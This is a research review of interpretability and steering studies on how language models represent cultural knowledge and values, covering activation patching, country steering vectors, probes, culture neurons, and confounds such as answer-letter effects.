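Veselovsky and colleagues used activation patching on Gemma 2 9B to find the layers at which each cue changes the answer. To test language, they paired an English question that had numbered options, such as George and Sergey, with a Russian translation that had lettered options. They copied the activation at the last token of the Russian prompt into the English run, one layer at a time. If the copied activation contained a finished answer, the model would reply with a letter, even though the English options were numbered. If it contained only a leaning toward Russian answers, the model would reply with the number for Sergey.

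Copies from early layers made little difference, and copies from late layers produced a letter. The probability of Sergey's number rose sharply at about layer 23 of 42 and fell again at about layer 30. In another test, the team copied from a prompt that named the country into a prompt in the same language that didn't name it, and the local answer became more likely at the same layers. Both cues therefore take effect after the model has processed much of the question but before it selects an option.

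Language had a weaker effect than naming the country. This may be because language alone often fails to bring out the local answer, so the copied activation carries no local leaning. A second test makes that explanation less likely. The team built a vector only from cases in which the local language had produced the local answer, subtracting the activations for the same questions in English. Adding this vector to Russian questions raised the share of local answers from 53 to 61 per cent, while a vector built by naming the country raised it to 79 per cent. Language seems to have a smaller effect even when it works as a cue. The shared layers don't establish that the two cues use the same direction.

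### A steering vector that carries over to other cultures

To build the vector for a country, Veselovsky and colleagues subtracted the average activation for questions without a country from the average for the same questions with, for example, "I live in Turkey". They then tested whether part of this vector is common to all cultures. For each country c, they averaged the vectors of the other countries:

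$$\mathbf{v}_{\mathrm{shared}}^{(c)} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k\neq c}\mathbf{v}_{k}$$

where n is the number of countries, here five. The shared vector for Turkey contains nothing computed from Turkish prompts. If it makes Turkish questions more likely to get Turkish answers, it must work together with information already in the prompt, such as its language. The table shows how often Gemma 2 9B chose the local answer, first with two options and then with five.

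| Country and number of options | Language alone | Shared vector | Country's own vector | Country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, two | 56.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% | 91.3% |
| Russia, two | 55.1% | 69.1% | 74.4% | 85.8% |
| France, two | 59.7% | 63.8% | 67.2% | 89.5% |
| Turkey, five | 28.5% | 44.1% | 52.6% | 84.1% |
| Russia, five | 28.6% | 56.5% | 54.2% | 91.4% |
| France, five | 23.3% | 29.2% | 30.8% | 86.0% |

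The shared vector may mean only "not American", because one of the two options was always American. This would explain why subtracting the vector, instead of adding it, worked best for getting more American answers to English questions.

The version with five options, one from each culture, is a better test. A vector that merely ruled out the American option could have raised the Turkish share from 28.5 to 44.1 per cent only if about 35 per cent of the original answers had been American, and for Russia nearly half would have to have been. More importantly, adding the shared vector to English questions now raised the share of American answers from 21.9 to 37.1 per cent, which a "not American" direction could not do. Some common component probably makes the model rely more on whatever culture the prompt implies. However, the figures are the best results from several layers and vector strengths,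 so a gain as small as France's could be luck.

Steering recovered much less than naming the country did. One reason may be that the team added the vector at a single layer and only to newly generated tokens, while a country's name can affect every later token at every layer. Another is that the vectors are imprecise. When the team steered with the Turkish vector and asked in English for a traditional dance, the model described the dabke, from Lebanon and its neighbours, and when they asked for a local recipe, it gave a Syrian dip. The vector for Bangladesh produced a dance from southern India.

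The effect of steering also depends on the kind of question. A vector built only from questions about names raised the share of local answers from 43 to 67 per cent on questions about cities, but only from 75 to 77 per cent on CulturalBench, an existing set of questions about customs and everyday life. Questions about the user's likely name or city mainly test whether the model infers where the user lives, so the steering results are better evidence of a direction for the user's location than of one for cultural beliefs.

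### How far a country's name moves the activations

*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) presents CultureLens, a benchmark of 9,261 scenarios based on an online guide to customs in 75 countries. In one scenario, a guest at a birthday party hands the host a wrapped present, and the model has to advise the host what to do. According to the guide, people in Indonesia set the gift aside and open it later. Three models gave free-form advice, and two other models judged whether it fitted the documented custom. Naming the country raised the share of advice that fitted from 43.7 to 58.2 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, from 40.4 to 63.2 for Gemma 3 12B and from 51.9 to 74.5 for Qwen 3.5 27B.

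The team also measured how far the country's name moved the activation at the last token before the reply:

$$\sigma = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{h}_{\mathrm{country}}-\mathbf{h}_{\mathrm{none}}\rVert}{\lVert \mathbf{h}_{\mathrm{none}}\rVert}$$

In all three models, naming the United States moved the activation less than naming any of the other 74 countries. The movement was about half the average for countries outside the English-speaking world in Llama and Gemma, and about three quarters of it in Qwen. The further naming a country moved the activation, the more it tended to improve how well the advice fit, with correlations of 0.56 for Llama, 0.49 for Gemma and 0.65 for Qwen. Arif and colleagues conclude that a model given no country already behaves as if it had been told "the United States".

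The advice supports that conclusion. When the prompt named no country, the advice fitted the customs of the five English-speaking countries 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of the other 70. The link between movement in the model's internal representations and improvement in its advice is less informative than it looks, because a larger movement just before the reply may only mean that the model is about to give different advice. Measuring the movement at the words that describe the situation would help show whether the model represents the situation differently or is only preparing a different reply.

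### False claims about a country

A model could retain cultural knowledge internally even when its answer is wrong. To test this, Arif and colleagues wrote prompts that named a country and then stated the opposite of its real custom, for example that people in Indonesia open gifts as soon as they receive them. The share of advice that fitted the real custom fell to 17.6 per cent in Llama, 16.2 per cent in Gemma and 42.9 per cent in Qwen, all lower than when the prompt named no country.

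The team then left the false claim in the prompt but blocked the reply's tokens from attending to it. In Qwen, where most layers have no attention weights to block, they instead overwrote the claim's activations with the average activation of the scenario's text. The table shows how often the advice fitted the real custom, counting only customs that the model got right when the prompt named the country and made no claim.

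| Intervention on the false claim | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5% | 17.6% | 53.3% |
| Blocked in a few middle layers | 66.0% | 73.2% | – |
| Blocked in all layers | 88.9% | 85.7% | – |
| Erased before the middle layers | 84.7% | 86.0% | 93.4% |

For customs that the models got wrong when given only the country, blocking the claim in all layers led to fitting advice only 14 per cent of the time in Llama and 26 per cent in Gemma. So blocking the claim mostly restored answers that the models could already produce. This is good evidence that a false statement about a country overrides a model's knowledge without destroying it.

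However, the near-complete recovery was almost guaranteed. Each token can draw only on earlier ones, and the country came before the false claim in the standard prompt, so the claim could not have changed the activations at the country's name. Blocking the claim everywhere nearly recreates a prompt without it. Across the whole sample, Llama gave fitting advice 58.0 per cent of the time when the claim was blocked and 58.8 per cent when the prompt did not contain it.

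The claim affects the reply through surprisingly few layers. Blocking it only in layers 12 to 15 of Llama's 32 achieved 73 per cent of the full effect, and blocking it in layers 18 to 23 of Gemma's 48 achieved 86 per cent. Blocking it in an equally wide band of later layers did almost nothing. True and false claims affected the reply at the same depth, so the models don't seem to check whether a claim is true before using it.

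These interventions leave open whether the activation that produces the wrong advice still contains any trace of the real custom. To look for one, the team calculated what remains after adding the separate effects of the country and the claim:

$$\mathbf{I} = \mathbf{h}_{\mathrm{both}}-\mathbf{h}_{\mathrm{country}}-\mathbf{h}_{\mathrm{claim}}+\mathbf{h}_{\mathrm{none}}$$

If the two effects added up, as in the simplest version of the shared-core view, the remainder I would be zero. In the early layers, a true claim and a false one about the same custom gave almost identical remainders, with cosines of 0.96 to 0.99. By the middle layers, the cosine had fallen to about 0.7, so the internal representations of all three models reflect in some way whether a claim fits the country. In Llama and Gemma, this difference predicted whether the model would resist the false claim only slightly better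 than chance, scoring 0.575 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.73 in Qwen, which resisted most often.

Naming the country can make a false claim about a custom more persuasive. Without a country, Llama's advice followed the real custom in 28 per cent of cases despite the false claim. With the country named, that share fell to 18 per cent. It also fell in Gemma, but hardly changed in Qwen. The wording around the claim mattered more. When the user expressed doubt about the claim, the share rose to 43 per cent in Llama, 60 in Gemma and 91 in Qwen. When the prompt attributed the claim to a guide to local customs, the share fell below 8 per cent in all three models.

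Llama and Qwen could give the same wrong advice but treat the false claim behind it differently. When told falsely that Swedes consider it rude to decline a second helping, Llama stated this as a fact about Sweden, although it had said the opposite when given only the country. In a small sample of replies that went along with a false claim, Qwen usually attributed the claim to the prompt, and in a third of them it also mentioned the real practice. Qwen's replies resemble a role kept separate from the facts, while Llama's look more like an adopted belief. However, the blocking experiment shows that the real custom was still available to Llama.

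### Recognising a culture and recalling its gods

A question about mythology can have one correct answer in each culture. Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026), in *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, took 27 roles, such as the supreme sky god, from a standard catalogue of folklore and identified the figure who fills each role in each of ten traditions. They gave 18 open-weight models of 1 to 34 billion parameters sentences such as "Jupiter embodies the role of the supreme sky god" and trained a linear probe to identify the tradition from the activations at the figure's name. They also tested the reverse, naming the tradition and asking for the figure.

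On average, the probe identified the tradition in 79 per cent of cases, but the models produced the right name in only 26 per cent. In every model, the most common outcome was a correct probe and a wrong answer. Chelombitko and colleagues conclude that the models represent the cultural distinctions but lose them when turning activations into words.

The comparison doesn't quite support that conclusion, because the probe is given the name and has to classify its culture, whereas the model has to produce the name from the culture. Someone may recognise Ukko as Finnish and still be unable to name the Finnish sky god. Spelling also helps the probe, since a classifier that used only the letters in the names was right 60 per cent of the time.

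The team partly addressed this by letting the models choose among the ten figures who fill the same role. Average accuracy rose to 67 per cent, so the models could recognise much of what they had failed to recall, though recognition is easier than recall in this format too. If the models had retrieved the right name and then replaced it with a famous one, they should have tended to repeat the same wrong name. Instead, when a model got all five phrasings of a question wrong, its answers began with the same word only 1.1 per cent of the time. Confusion with a dominant tradition is clearer when the models choose from a list, where about half of the wrong answers for Roman figures were their Greek counterparts.

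The timing results are more consistent across models. The probe worked best early in some Gemma models and late in several others, but never later than the point at which the correct name began to appear in logit-lens readings, which happened only in the last 12 per cent of layers. Patching between questions about two cultures had its greatest effect in the last quarter of the layers, typically about 89 per cent of the way through. The culture is therefore readable before it determines the answer, though not always early. A late patch is bound to be effective because the activation it copies already contains much of the chosen name.

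In Gemma 2 9B, by contrast, the local answer became more likely between 55 and 70 per cent of the way through the model. The prompt listed the possible answers, so the model only had to favour one of them. A model that has to produce a god's name must also retrieve it and turn it into tokens, which may explain the difference in depth.

Asking about a tradition in a language associated with it didn't help on average. When the question named the tradition in both languages, the models were right 23 per cent of the time in English and 19 per cent in languages such as Finnish, Hindi and Modern Greek. But they got some questions right in only one of the two languages. Counting an answer in either language as a success raised the rate by 8 percentage points, so some names were easier to retrieve in one language than in the other.

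### Culture neurons and nationality probes

Masking neurons shows which ones a model's answers about culture depend on. In *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each neuron contributed to correct answers about everyday life in 16 countries. They excluded neurons that only responded to a country's name. The neurons they kept made up less than 1 per cent of the total in each of six models and were mostly in the early and middle MLP layers. Masking these neurons by setting them to zero cut Gemma 3 12B's accuracy on new topics from 64 to 38 per cent, while masking the same number of random neurons left it at 64 per cent.

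Even the highest-scoring of these neurons in Gemma helped on only 29 per cent of the questions, spread over many topics and countries, so it probably contributes to particular pieces of knowledge rather than to cultural knowledge in general. Neurons tied to one country also supported knowledge of related countries. Masking the neurons for Mexico hurt performance most on questions about Mexico, followed by questions about Spain.

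An earlier study, *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Namazifard and Galke, 2025), looked for neurons that were active mainly on text from one culture and found them elsewhere, mostly in the upper layers. On average, 57 per cent of these neurons were not also specific to the culture's language. Yamamoto and colleagues could not reproduce the method's results in Gemma 3 12B, where masking the neurons it selected barely changed the model's results on their tests. A neuron can be active on Danish text without contributing to correct answers about Denmark, so the two methods may be finding different things.

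A nationality can also be easy to detect in a model's activations without being visible in its text. Jackson, Li and Edelstein (2026), in *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states*, had Gemma 3 4B write 270 introductions to research articles as a British or Chinese academic. A probe identified the nationality from the activations with 97 per cent accuracy. A classifier that used only the words of the texts did no better than chance, and features such as hedging and the passive voice, measured over whole sentences, did not differ significantly between the two nationalities. But every new token could attend to the instruction that named the nationality, so the probe may have detected little more than a copy of that instruction. Jackson and colleagues also did not test whether the information affected the writing.

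### Values and the relations among concepts

A model can correctly report a culture's names, cities, gods and etiquette for opening presents without changing how it relates modesty or obedience to goodness. Even tests described as measuring values often measure factual knowledge. In WorldValuesBench, which Yamamoto and colleagues used as one of their tests, a model predicts how people in a given country answered a survey. Luther and Brown reworded Hofstede's questions to ask about "the average person", so a model told to answer for China could treat them as questions about Chinese people. Masking the culture neurons reliably worsened predictions on WorldValuesBench in only three of six models, and two others improved slightly. The neurons' role in representing other people's values is therefore less certain than their role in everyday cultural knowledge.

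CultureLens provides the closest link between values and the geometry of activations. Arif and colleagues averaged the activations for each country's scenarios and measured the cosine distances between countries. They then compared these distances with differences in how people in 43 of the countries answered the World Values Survey, which covers attitudes to subjects such as family, religion and authority. The correlations were 0.34 for Llama, 0.28 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen. Adjusting for geography lowered them to 0.25, 0.23 and 0.44, so the models were not just grouping neighbouring countries together.

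Some of this agreement may come from the scenarios rather than the country's name. A model wrote each country's scenarios from descriptions of that country's customs. Two countries with similar values may therefore have similar scenarios, which would produce similar activations even without the countries' names in the prompt. Subtracting the activation for the same scenario without the country's name would remove this effect. The team did this in another analysis but not in the comparison with the survey.

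The same problem affects a test of whether a false claim changes the distances between the countries' representations. In Llama, the distances with a false claim correlated at 0.96 with those from the country alone, but both cases used the same scenarios, which would have kept the correlation high. Comparing true and false claims is more reliable. In Qwen's last layer, the correlation was 0.94 with true claims and 0.79 with false ones, so a false claim alters how that model represents the countries relative to one another.

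A layout of countries doesn't show how the model arranges value concepts. Turkey and Sweden can be far apart while the angle between tradition and goodness is the same under both. Even a large σ could come from a uniform shift, which leaves every axis unchanged. The remainder **I** in the false-claim experiment shows that a country's effect depends partly on the claim that accompanies it, but the experiment did not cover opposed words such as "good" and "bad".

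Researchers could make the missing measurement by adapting Kozlowski and colleagues' method for political personas. They would replace the instruction to answer as a liberal or conservative with "I live in Turkey" or "I live in Sweden", and rebuild the axes for concepts such as tradition, obedience and goodness under each prompt. The layout of countries would provide a check, because if naming a country reorganises value concepts, countries with similar survey answers should also produce similar angles between the axes.

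## What steering toward cultural values shows

Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, came close to making this measurement. They extracted a value direction from each of three small models, once with a national profile in the prompt and once without. They used both directions to steer the models toward the answers of people in Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam.

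If adding a direction makes a model answer more like people in India, the direction can affect its answers. As with other steering results, the model may still not use that direction when a prompt merely mentions India. The direction also may not represent values, because adding it could bring the model's average answers closer to a country's just by making the model less sure of every answer or making it favour one answer letter over another.

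### The two Inglehart–Welzel axes

The targets are positions on a map of cultures that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel developed from international survey data. Its first axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. According to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), this axis measures how important religious doctrine is in a society. *Exploring the Unknown* (2011) adds that traditional societies stress deference to authority, are highly patriotic and reject divorce, abortion and euthanasia. The second axis runs from survival to self-expression values. Survival values are associated with putting security first, distrusting others, being unhappy, rejecting homosexuality and not signing petitions.

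Dang and colleagues took five survey questions for each axis and turned them into 600 dilemmas about family, work and the law, each with two options. For example, the question of how important religion is in one's life became a choice about whether a company should replace religious holidays with elective ones. They used half of the dilemmas to build steering vectors and the other half to test them. The model's score for a dilemma is

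$$P = \frac{e^{z_{\mathrm{pos}}}}{e^{z_{\mathrm{pos}}}+e^{z_{\mathrm{neg}}}}$$

where z is the model's raw score for the letter, A or B, that stands for an option. P is close to 1 when the model strongly prefers the secular-rational or self-expression option. The team assigned the letters at random, averaged P for each survey question and converted the ten averages into a position on the map.

Sixty-five people in Vietnam answered both the survey and the dilemmas, to test whether the two measure the same values. Their survey answers correlated significantly with their choices in the matching dilemmas for six of the ten questions. The correlation was negative for one of those six, trust, so the dilemmas worked as intended for at most five questions.

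### Steering along one axis moves the other

Each steering vector is a difference in means:

$$\mathbf{v}=\bar{\mathbf{a}}^{+}-\bar{\mathbf{a}}^{-},\qquad \mathbf{h}\leftarrow\mathbf{h}+\alpha\mathbf{v}$$

Here ā⁺ is the average activation when each dilemma is followed by its secular-rational or self-expression option, ā⁻ is the average with the opposite options, and α is the steering strength. The team tried every layer at a strength of 0.2 and kept the four with the largest effects in each model. These were layers 8, 9, 11 and 12 of 28 in Llama 3.2 3B, 16 to 19 of 36 in Qwen 3 4B, and 12 to 15 of 34 in Gemma 3 4B. Negative strengths moved the models the opposite way. The models' positions stopped changing beyond a strength of about 0.5 to 0.6.

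Steering along one axis also moved the models along the other. Dang and colleagues call this entanglement and measure it as

$$E=\frac{|\Delta d_{\mathrm{unintended}}|}{|\Delta d_{\mathrm{intended}}|}$$

E was 0.72 for Llama, 0.77 for Gemma and 0.81 for Qwen. A push that moved Llama one unit along the intended axis therefore also moved it 0.72 units along the other, so its path ran about 36 degrees away from the intended one. When the prompt also contained a national profile, E fell to 0.53 for Llama but only to 0.73 for Gemma and 0.74 for Qwen.

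The two axes also correlate across real countries, at 0.474, and Dang and colleagues suggest that the models mirror this dependency. But if the axes have similar scales, that correlation predicts about half a unit of movement on the second axis for each unit on the first, less than they found without a profile. E also leaves out the sign of the movement, so a shift against the human pattern counts the same as one that follows it. Some of the entanglement may come from the scoring. The team placed models on the map with a factor analysis, which usually gives each question some weight on both axes, so a model that changed only its answers about God could move on both. E therefore doesn't measure the angle between two directions inside the model.

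### The same direction with and without a country prompt

Dang and colleagues wrote a profile of a typical person from each country. The Indian profile describes Aarav, who considers God very important, is very proud of his nationality and thinks abortion is rarely justifiable. They put the profile before every text and extracted the vector again. Because the vector is a difference in means, the profile's effect would cancel out if it only shifted every activation by the same amount. A real difference between the vectors would mean that the profile changes how the model separates traditional from secular options, beyond marking the speaker as Indian.

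The team then steered with each version while the profile was in the prompt. The table shows how much closer each method brought the model to the country's position, compared with no prompt or steering. The starting distances ranged from 1.71 to 3.90.

| Model and method | Denmark | India | Mexico | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, profile only | 0.95 | 1.12 | 0.88 | 1.87 |
| Gemma, vector extracted without profile | 0.50 | 2.91 | 2.30 | 1.38 |
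| Gemma, vector extracted with profile | 0.04 | 2.67 | 1.97 | 2.09 |
| Llama, profile only | 0.03 | 0.25 | −0.11 | 0.27 |
| Llama, vector extracted without profile | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Llama, vector extracted with profile | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Qwen, profile only | 0.05 | 1.19 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Qwen, vector extracted without profile | 1.61 | 2.95 | 3.22 | 2.67 |
| Qwen, vector extracted with profile | 1.62 | 2.97 | 3.19 | 2.76 |

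In Llama and Qwen, the vectors extracted with and without the profile worked about equally well for every country. In Gemma, their results differed by up to 0.71, and the two vectors worked best at different strengths. For Denmark, the best strength was 0.06 for the vector extracted without the profile and 0.54 for the one extracted with it. These results are some evidence that the profile changed the vector in Gemma, but little evidence that it did in the other two models.

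Dang and colleagues describe the results differently, reporting similar positions for Llama and Gemma but distinct paths for each country in Qwen. Both descriptions can be true, because two positions can be equally far from a target but on different sides of it. In Qwen, however, the two positions for Vietnam were only 0.30 and 0.21 units from the target, so they can't have been far apart.

Neither description shows whether the direction changed. The team tuned the strength separately for each vector, which would hide a difference in length and could hide some difference in direction. Very different vectors can also have similar effects. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) built vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt and found that they steered about equally well but pointed in different directions. *On the Non-Identifiability of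 Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as a general problem, since behaviour alone can't identify one vector among several with equivalent effects.

Dang and colleagues don't report the cosine between the two vectors, which is the obvious comparison. Han and colleagues did measure the overlap for prompts that named a value, and found that the prompted and unprompted directions were related but distinct. For countries, the cosine would need a baseline, such as the cosine between two vectors built without a profile from separate halves of the dilemmas. Even a clear difference could reflect either values or compliance with the profile, because the traditional option is usually also the one in character for Aarav. Han and colleagues' prompted vectors mixed values with compliance in the same way.

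### Cultural features in free-form writing

Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, built their steering vectors from sparse-autoencoder features instead of raw activations. They ran 4,334 statements about 22 countries through Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and selected the features whose activity was most informative about the country. They then averaged these features over each country's statements to get its profile. To steer toward Thailand, for example, they subtracted the average profile of the other 21 countries from the Thai profile, converted the result back into an ordinary activation vector and added it at every layer.

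Many of the features have recognisable subjects. A feature for olives and olive oil is active for Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey, and one for tea is active for 18 of the 22 countries. Other features are specific to one country, such as those for Japanese governance or sanctions on Russia. This fits the shared-core view, because many of the same features are active across countries, but in different amounts.

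Two language models judged creative writing by Gemma 2 9B. Steered text from a prompt that did not mention the country beat text from a prompt that named it in 48 per cent of comparisons for cultural faithfulness and lost in 24 per cent. It won 53 per cent of comparisons for the rarity of its cultural references and lost 17 per cent. Part of this advantage comes from how Khanuja and colleagues chose the steering strength. For each country, they picked the smallest strength at which steering scored higher than naming the country, provided the text remained fluent. A more informative result is that steering also helped when the prompt already named the country, winning 55 per cent of comparisons for faithfulness.

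The effect varied widely by country. Steering toward Thailand won 19 of 25 comparisons for faithfulness and lost 3, while steering toward Egypt won 5 and lost 11. When the prompt also named Egypt, steering won 13 and lost 5. The researchers suggest that the Egyptian vector carries relevant knowledge but doesn't identify the country well enough without its name. The shared localisation vector of Veselovsky and colleagues also depended on cues in the prompt.

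These results are good evidence that a model has more local knowledge than it uses by default. They are much weaker evidence about values, because a story can mention the right food and institutions without expressing a different view of obedience or religion.

### A country vector that barely helped

A single steering vector did poorly in *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues, 2026). The study used 310 dilemmas for each of 20 countries about whom a self-driving car should spare. It compared a model's preferences on six attributes, such as age, sex and number of lives, with those that people in each country had expressed. The misalignment score is the distance between the two sets of preferences, so lower is better.

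The main method combines a model's answers under four personas for each country (three for age groups and one for the whole population). It also pulls each answer toward the average of earlier answers for that country. This lowered the score of Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, from 0.454 to 0.346, while steering with one vector per country lowered it only to 0.430. Each vector came from pairs of instructions, such as one to answer as someone from the country with its typical values and one to answer as someone with the opposite values.

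Dao-Sy and colleagues suggest that one fixed direction is poorly suited to a target with six separate parts. A country may favour the young more than the model does and favour women less, and steering along one direction can't correct both errors unless that direction happens to shift both preferences as needed. This is plausible, but their test of steering was weak. They steered at only one layer and one strength, and they acknowledge that a more thorough search might do better. Dang and colleagues searched over layers and strengths, and they had only two coordinates to match.

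The paper's checks on its main method raise a more serious problem for all studies of this kind. Dividing Phi-4's preference for one option over the other by 3 makes its answers less extreme without favouring any country. This lowered the misalignment score to 0.420, a larger improvement than the country vectors gave, and dividing by 8 lowered it to 0.381. Giving the main method the wrong country's survey profile also did little harm. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the score was 0.356 with the right profile and 0.359 with the most different one available. The larger Qwen 2.5 14B was more sensitive, with a difference of about 0.02.

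Moving closer to a country's answers can therefore mean moving toward the middle of the scale. The models that Dang and colleagues tested started out strongly secular and inclined toward self-expression, so making their answers less one-sided would bring them closer to India's even if the models hadn't adopted Indian values. The steering strengths fit this explanation. According to the paper's formula, a positive strength pushes a model toward secular and self-expression values, which should take it further from India, but the best strengths for India were positive in all three models. At a strength of 0.2, the self-expression vector also moved Llama toward survival values, the opposite of self-expression values, in all three kinds of dilemma. A reversed sign somewhere in the procedure would explain both results equally well.

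Two controls would help separate these explanations. Steering with a random vector of the same length would show how much of the movement comes from disturbing the model. Comparing the steered answers with every country's position would show whether steering toward India brings the model closer to India in particular. The profiles also complicate the original test, because they state a country's typical answers to the same ten survey questions that define its position.

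### How a vector can shift letters instead of values

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, tested whether steering effects persist when a question encodes its answers differently. Their dataset labels a behaviour taboo, normal or expected depending on the situation. For example, cooking on a boat is expected of the chef but taboo for the engineer. They built the steering vectors from activations taken just before the answer, using prompts that always listed taboo as A, normal as B and expected as C.

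At that point, the activation for an expected behaviour encodes both that the behaviour is expected and that the next token should be "C". Subtracting the activations for taboo behaviours leaves a vector that combines "expected rather than taboo" with "C rather than A". If the test questions use the same letters, both parts improve the score, and nobody can tell how much each contributed.

Gao and colleagues therefore kept each vector fixed and reassigned the letters. If "expected" is now A and "normal" is C, a vector that encodes the meaning should raise the likelihood of A, while one that encodes the letter should still raise the likelihood of C. The table gives the average change in log likelihood across four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, after subtracting the effect of random vectors.

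| Meaning of A, B and C | Change toward the original letter | Change toward the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

The effect mostly followed the letters, and a small part of each vector was responsible. The team split each vector into the part along the directions to which the letter scores were most sensitive, and the rest. The first part had 15.4 per cent of the vector's squared length but kept 96.3 per cent of the letter effect. The rest followed the meaning no better than the whole vector did, so it contained no clean value direction.

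The problem varies with the model, the task and the depth of the intervention. When the symbols and the order of the options also varied, Qwen 2.5 7B followed the meaning more than the letter. So did the models on average in a task that involved rating actions as bad, ok or good. Halfway through the models, the vectors followed the meaning slightly more than the letter, but in deeper layers they followed the letter more. Vectors taken before the answer options appeared had almost no letter effect.

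Dang and colleagues avoid the most direct form of this problem by building their vectors from the wording of the options, steering at or before the middle of each model and assigning the letters at random in the tests. But random letters don't remove the problem entirely. Suppose a model prefers secular options by 2 in log-odds, which gives an average P of 0.88, and a vector only adds 4 to the log-odds of A. When the secular option is A, P rises to nearly 1. When it is B, P falls to 0.12. The average is 0.56, so the model seems to have become much more traditional although its values haven't changed.

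The same push would also lower the scores on the other axis, and its effect would level off as the averages approached 0.5. It could therefore produce the same patterns of entanglement and saturation that Dang and colleagues observed. The best evidence against this explanation is that negative strengths reversed the movement, since a push toward B should also move the averages toward 0.5. But if the model already leaned toward A, a small push toward B would first cancel that lean and make its answers more secular. Scoring every dilemma with the letters assigned both ways, before and after steering, would reveal such a shift.

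Testing steering vectors on free-form answers avoids answer letters altogether, and it sometimes leads to a different conclusion about whether a vector works. Gao and colleagues tested published vectors on two Llama 2 models and found that one for refusal greatly raised multiple-choice scores without making the models refuse more in open conversation. A vector for sycophancy failed the multiple-choice test but made the models' replies more sycophantic.

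Bounhar, Elbadry and colleagues (2026), in *YaPO*, found a similar split for culture. In Gemma 2 2B, plain difference-in-means vectors raised multiple-choice accuracy for Brazil, Mozambique and Portugal from 26 to 43 per cent when the question named the country. The same method cut the score for free-form answers from 5.8 to 2.6 out of 10, so the multiple-choice gain didn't mean that the model had become better at answering as someone from those countries. Bounhar and colleagues suggest that one averaged direction is too coarse for long answers and suppresses culturally specific detail. Sparse vectors that they trained on preferred answers reached 44 per cent on multiple choice and 5.9 on free-form answers, so steering doesn't always lower the free-form score.
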